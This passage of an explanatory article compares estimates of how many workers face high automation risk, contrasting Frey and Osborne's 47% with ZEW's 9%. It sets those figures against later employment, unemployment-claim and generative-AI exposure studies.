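The yes-or-no result also depended heavily on how much agreement the researchers required. The result fell to 24% with a threshold of 50% and rose to 57% with a threshold of 90%. A strict threshold leaves only clear cases to learn from, so the model sorts workers more confidently into two groups. Frey and Osborne's workshop resembles the strict version because they labelled only the occupations they were most sure about.

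But Nedelkoska and Quintini used the workshop's clear labels and still got a share of 10% for the United States, so the predictors and the form of the model must affect the share too.

Stephany and Lorenz considered the lower estimates more plausible, partly because the fractional model's predictions correlated better with data not used to train it (0.68, against slightly above 0.6). The comparison is not quite fair, because one model predicted average opinions and the other predicted clear verdicts.

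### Which comparisons isolate task variation

The table lists the main estimates. PwC's 38% and ZEW's 38% for median tasks come from different calculations and match only by coincidence.

| Estimate | Source of task data | Who gets a separate value | Predictors or method | Share of workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, US | O*NET | Each occupation | Nine bottleneck attributes | 47% |
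| Arntz and colleagues, US, median tasks | PIAAC | Each occupation | ZEW's regression | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues, US, own tasks | PIAAC | Each worker | ZEW's regression: 25 task shares and 17 other characteristics | 9% |
| PwC, US | PIAAC | Each worker | Tasks, job and worker characteristics | 38% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, US | PIAAC | Each worker | Tasks related to the bottlenecks | 10% |
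| Pouliakas, EU | European Skills and Jobs Survey | Each worker | Tasks and skill needs | 14% |
| Dengler and Matthes, Germany | BERUFENET, a German occupational database | Each occupation | Tasks classified by hand | 15% |
| Stephany and Lorenz, Austria, yes-or-no labels | PIAAC | Each worker | Tasks, job and worker characteristics | 45% |
| Stephany and Lorenz, Austria, average opinions | PIAAC | Each worker | The same | 12% |
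| Stephany and Lorenz, Austria, average opinions, median tasks | PIAAC | Each occupation's tasks | The same | 20% |

The 47% and 9% estimates differ in their data, predictors and model. Only two pairs in the table keep the model fixed while replacing median tasks with workers' own. The share at high risk falls by 29 points in ZEW's pair for the United States, from 38% to 9%, and by 8 points in the Austrian pair, from 20% to 12%.

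Both pairs also use medians. Falck and colleagues' figures suggest that with averages, taking account of differences between workers would raise the high-risk share. Their highest-risk group, food preparation assistants, averages 61% across all countries, so a count based on group averages would put nobody above the 70% cut-off. But the assistants' individual risks have a standard deviation of 17 points, and if they follow a bell curve, about three in ten assistants are above 70%.

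## What later evidence on jobs and AI says about the two estimates

Frey and Osborne and ZEW both estimated what machines could do, so growth in a high-risk occupation doesn't refute either estimate. Employment records can show whether occupations with higher automatability grew more slowly than others, but this tests only how the estimates rank occupations. The dispute between 47% and 9% is about how many workers belong above a cut-off, and a score could rank occupations perfectly while putting far too many or far too few workers above it.

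### Employment after 2013

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. An occupation with a probability of 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

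Coelli and Borland then tested whether the probabilities added anything to the older classification of work as routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. When they included those categories in the model, the 6.6-point difference shrank to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Routine cognitive occupations, mainly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Frey and Osborne had put 81% of routine cognitive employment at high risk, so most of their predictive success came from work that economists already expected computers to take over.

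Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides high-risk, for example, but their employment rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years. This is weak evidence about whether the work can be automated, because demand for care can grow for reasons unrelated to machines. Five years is also a short time to test an estimate that covers "perhaps a decade or two", though starting the comparison in 2010 gave much the same results.

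The gap was wider in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a brief on research by Georgieff and Milanez. They followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk scores. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the other half. But employment grew faster among food preparation assistants, the occupation with the largest share of jobs at high risk (50%), than in every other group except information technology professionals.

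Countries with a higher average risk did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggested that automation had raised productivity and lowered prices, which increased demand, much as ZEW had argued. ZEW had also expected people with few qualifications to bear most of the burden. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Yet their employment rate kept pace with that of other groups, largely because the number of people with little education fell along with demand for their work.

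Nedelkoska and Quintini scored the automation risk of individual workers. Georgieff and Milanez compared occupations, so they used each occupation's average score. Their result supports the ranking of occupations, but it can't be used to test whether workers with riskier tasks fared worse than colleagues in the same occupation.

### Unemployment claims

Employment totals can hide job losses. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten people who can run its new software, the total stays the same. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) therefore uses monthly records of people receiving unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupational group, it calculates recipients as a share of recipients and employed workers combined. It then measures how much of the variation in this rate can be explained by various exposure scores, which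 estimate how far a technology could affect the work in an occupation.

ZEW's score explained 10.7% of the variation, more than any other single score, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. Tasks may not be the only reason for ZEW's lead, because its regression also uses education and income, and people with less of either may be more likely to lose their jobs regardless of what machines can do. However, an occupation's share of graduates explained only 1.8%, so education alone probably can't account for the result. The unemployment records identify only broad occupational groups, so the test left out the differences between workers in the same occupation that set ZEW's method apart.

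Together, the scores explained 29.8% of the variation. Adding them to a model that already included education, skills, state and season raised the share explained from 57.4% to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues took the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledged that their design couldn't establish causation.

Causes are no easier to identify in the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Nine Raters, One Index*, a British study by Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), found that new job adverts in occupations more exposed to generative AI fell relative to others after the release. The relationship disappeared once they allowed for how many people in each occupation worked from home. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations also narrowed, but it had been narrowing since before the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated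 before ChatGPT* (2026), which tracks US unemployment risk by level of exposure, likewise found that the deterioration began before the release.

### The age of the labels

Most of these employment and unemployment records end before language models could write much useful code. Both estimates rest on even older judgements, the workshop labels of 2013.

Several of ZEW's coefficients now look dated. In the US regression, time spent programming (coefficient −4.515), reading professional publications (−4.069) or writing articles (−3.772) strongly lowers a worker's predicted automatability. For example, if a worker with a predicted automatability of 75% spent an extra 10% of her time programming, her prediction would fall to about 66%, below the high-risk cut-off, ignoring the tasks that this time replaces. If the programming coefficient were zero, she would remain high-risk at 75%.

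Language models can now generate text and code. In the updated version of their British study, Henseke and colleagues ranked information technology and telecommunications professionals second out of 78 occupations by exposure to generative AI.

AI agents, which choose their own tools and work through several steps towards a goal, can also take on longer pieces of work. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes agents that complete multi-step software engineering tasks and whole financial analyses, and resolve customer-service tickets without passing them to a person. In 2024, companies including Microsoft and Salesforce told investors that such agents were already in use for white-collar work.

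Time spent programming is no longer good evidence that a job is hard to automate, although these examples don't show that a machine can do a programmer's whole job.

Henseke and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of jobs with a new one based on exposure to generative AI. They had nine language models estimate the probability that generative AI could save at least 25% of the time needed for each of 44 tasks in each of 25 occupational groups. Writing and reading long documents were among the four most exposed tasks, while physical strength and stamina ranked last under every model. Workers' exposure had a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, so jobs rated safer in 2013 tend to be those where generative AI is more likely to save time.

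Both rankings could still be right, because they measure different things. Saving a quarter of the time on a task is much easier than doing the whole job, and a lawyer might use AI for hours a day even if a machine couldn't replace her. Henseke and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models share biases about what AI can do, but their scores agreed about as well with an index rated by people as with one rated by GPT-4.

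The same change in technology is visible in individual occupations. The workshop labelled dishwashers automatable, but they are among the ten least exposed occupations in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings. Dishwashing may suit a robot but give a language model almost nothing to do. The workshop also labelled technical writers and paralegals automatable, so its experts did not consider all document work safe from automation.

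ZEW estimated automatability separately for each worker but still relied on the workshop's judgments about what technology could do. Applying the old coefficients to a new survey would update the information on what workers do, but not those judgments. A current estimate would need new labels as well as new survey answers.

### Task scores that return to the occupation

Researchers have largely accepted ZEW's objection to rating whole occupations, at least for the first step of their calculations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a general move from scoring jobs to scoring tasks. It then combines its own task scores into one value per occupation, weighted by the share of time workers spend on each task. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes another approach, which weights every task in an occupation equally. Both approaches give two bookkeepers the same exposure score even if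 their duties differ.

Gupta and Kumar cite ZEW's work and call occupation-level labels "too coarse". They scored 4,577 task statements, then added up the scores within 236 occupations. By their calculation, 93.2% of these occupations will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The score multiplies AI's capability by an assumed rate of adoption, so it is partly a forecast of employers' behaviour. Neither ZEW's estimate nor Frey and Osborne's includes such a forecast.

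*From Occupations to Tasks* (2025) used the language model BERT to score tasks and found 25.1% of 974 occupations at substantial risk. It calls this result reasonable partly because it lies between 9% and 47%. But the 25.1% counts small and large occupations equally, while the other two figures are shares of workers, so lying between them is not evidence that it is right.

Researchers often have to use occupational averages, because many records of employment, pay and vacancies list the occupation but not the tasks. These averages are reasonable for comparing occupations, but they can't show how much workers in the same occupation differ.

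### Scores for individual workers

The British index keeps those differences. Henseke and colleagues averaged the exposure of each worker's tasks, weighting each task by how important the worker said it was. Suppose writing reports has an exposure of 0.8 and lifting has 0.1. A worker who rates the importance of writing at 1 and lifting at 0.25 scores (0.8 + 0.025) / 1.25 = 0.66. A colleague who reverses those ratings scores 0.24.

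Occupation still accounted for most of the differences between groups of workers. Graduates ranked 25.3 percentile points higher in exposure than people whose highest qualification was secondary, but only 2.7 points higher within the same detailed occupation. The average worker's exposure rank was 4.5 percentile points higher in the 2023–24 survey than in 2017, and nearly all of that increase came from growth in the more exposed occupations. Tasks within occupations hardly changed, unlike in the older German study that ZEW cited.

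Henseke and colleagues also applied their procedure to the second round of PIAAC, which covered 84,560 workers in 22 countries. Broad combinations of occupation and industry, together with country and personal characteristics, explained 78% of the variation in workers' exposure ranks. The other 22% includes both real differences between similar workers and errors in their answers. The procedure rates the same task differently in different occupational groups, so workers in the same group look more alike than they would if only their tasks were measured. The scores measure potential help from generative AI, so they don't update ZEW's 9%.

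Like the two earlier estimates, these depend on method. For the same workers and tasks, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on which language model supplied the ratings. In another test, raising the required time saving from a quarter to a half cut the share from 29% to 4%. The order of jobs was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between the nine models, so Henseke and colleagues used ranks for their main analyses.

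Surveys of AI use provide a different kind of evidence about colleagues. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses 2024 survey answers from about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. The exposure scores came from individual workers in the second round of PIAAC, but different workers answered the survey of AI use. Henseke therefore gave everyone in a two-digit occupational group the same value, the share of workers in that group with highly exposed jobs.

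Overall, 12% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, ranging from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed. Use rose more steeply with exposure among people with higher education, more abstract tasks or more say in workplace decisions, even within the same occupation. Henseke found no clear effect of AI use on whether workers reported losing tasks or gaining new ones.

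Melanie Arntz, who co-wrote the 9% estimate, has since studied AI use directly. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany and found that AI use depended strongly on skill and less on workplace or region. Many employees used AI, but not intensively. According to ZEW's press release *Employees Use AI*, more than half of all employees used it, mostly through tools their employers had not introduced.
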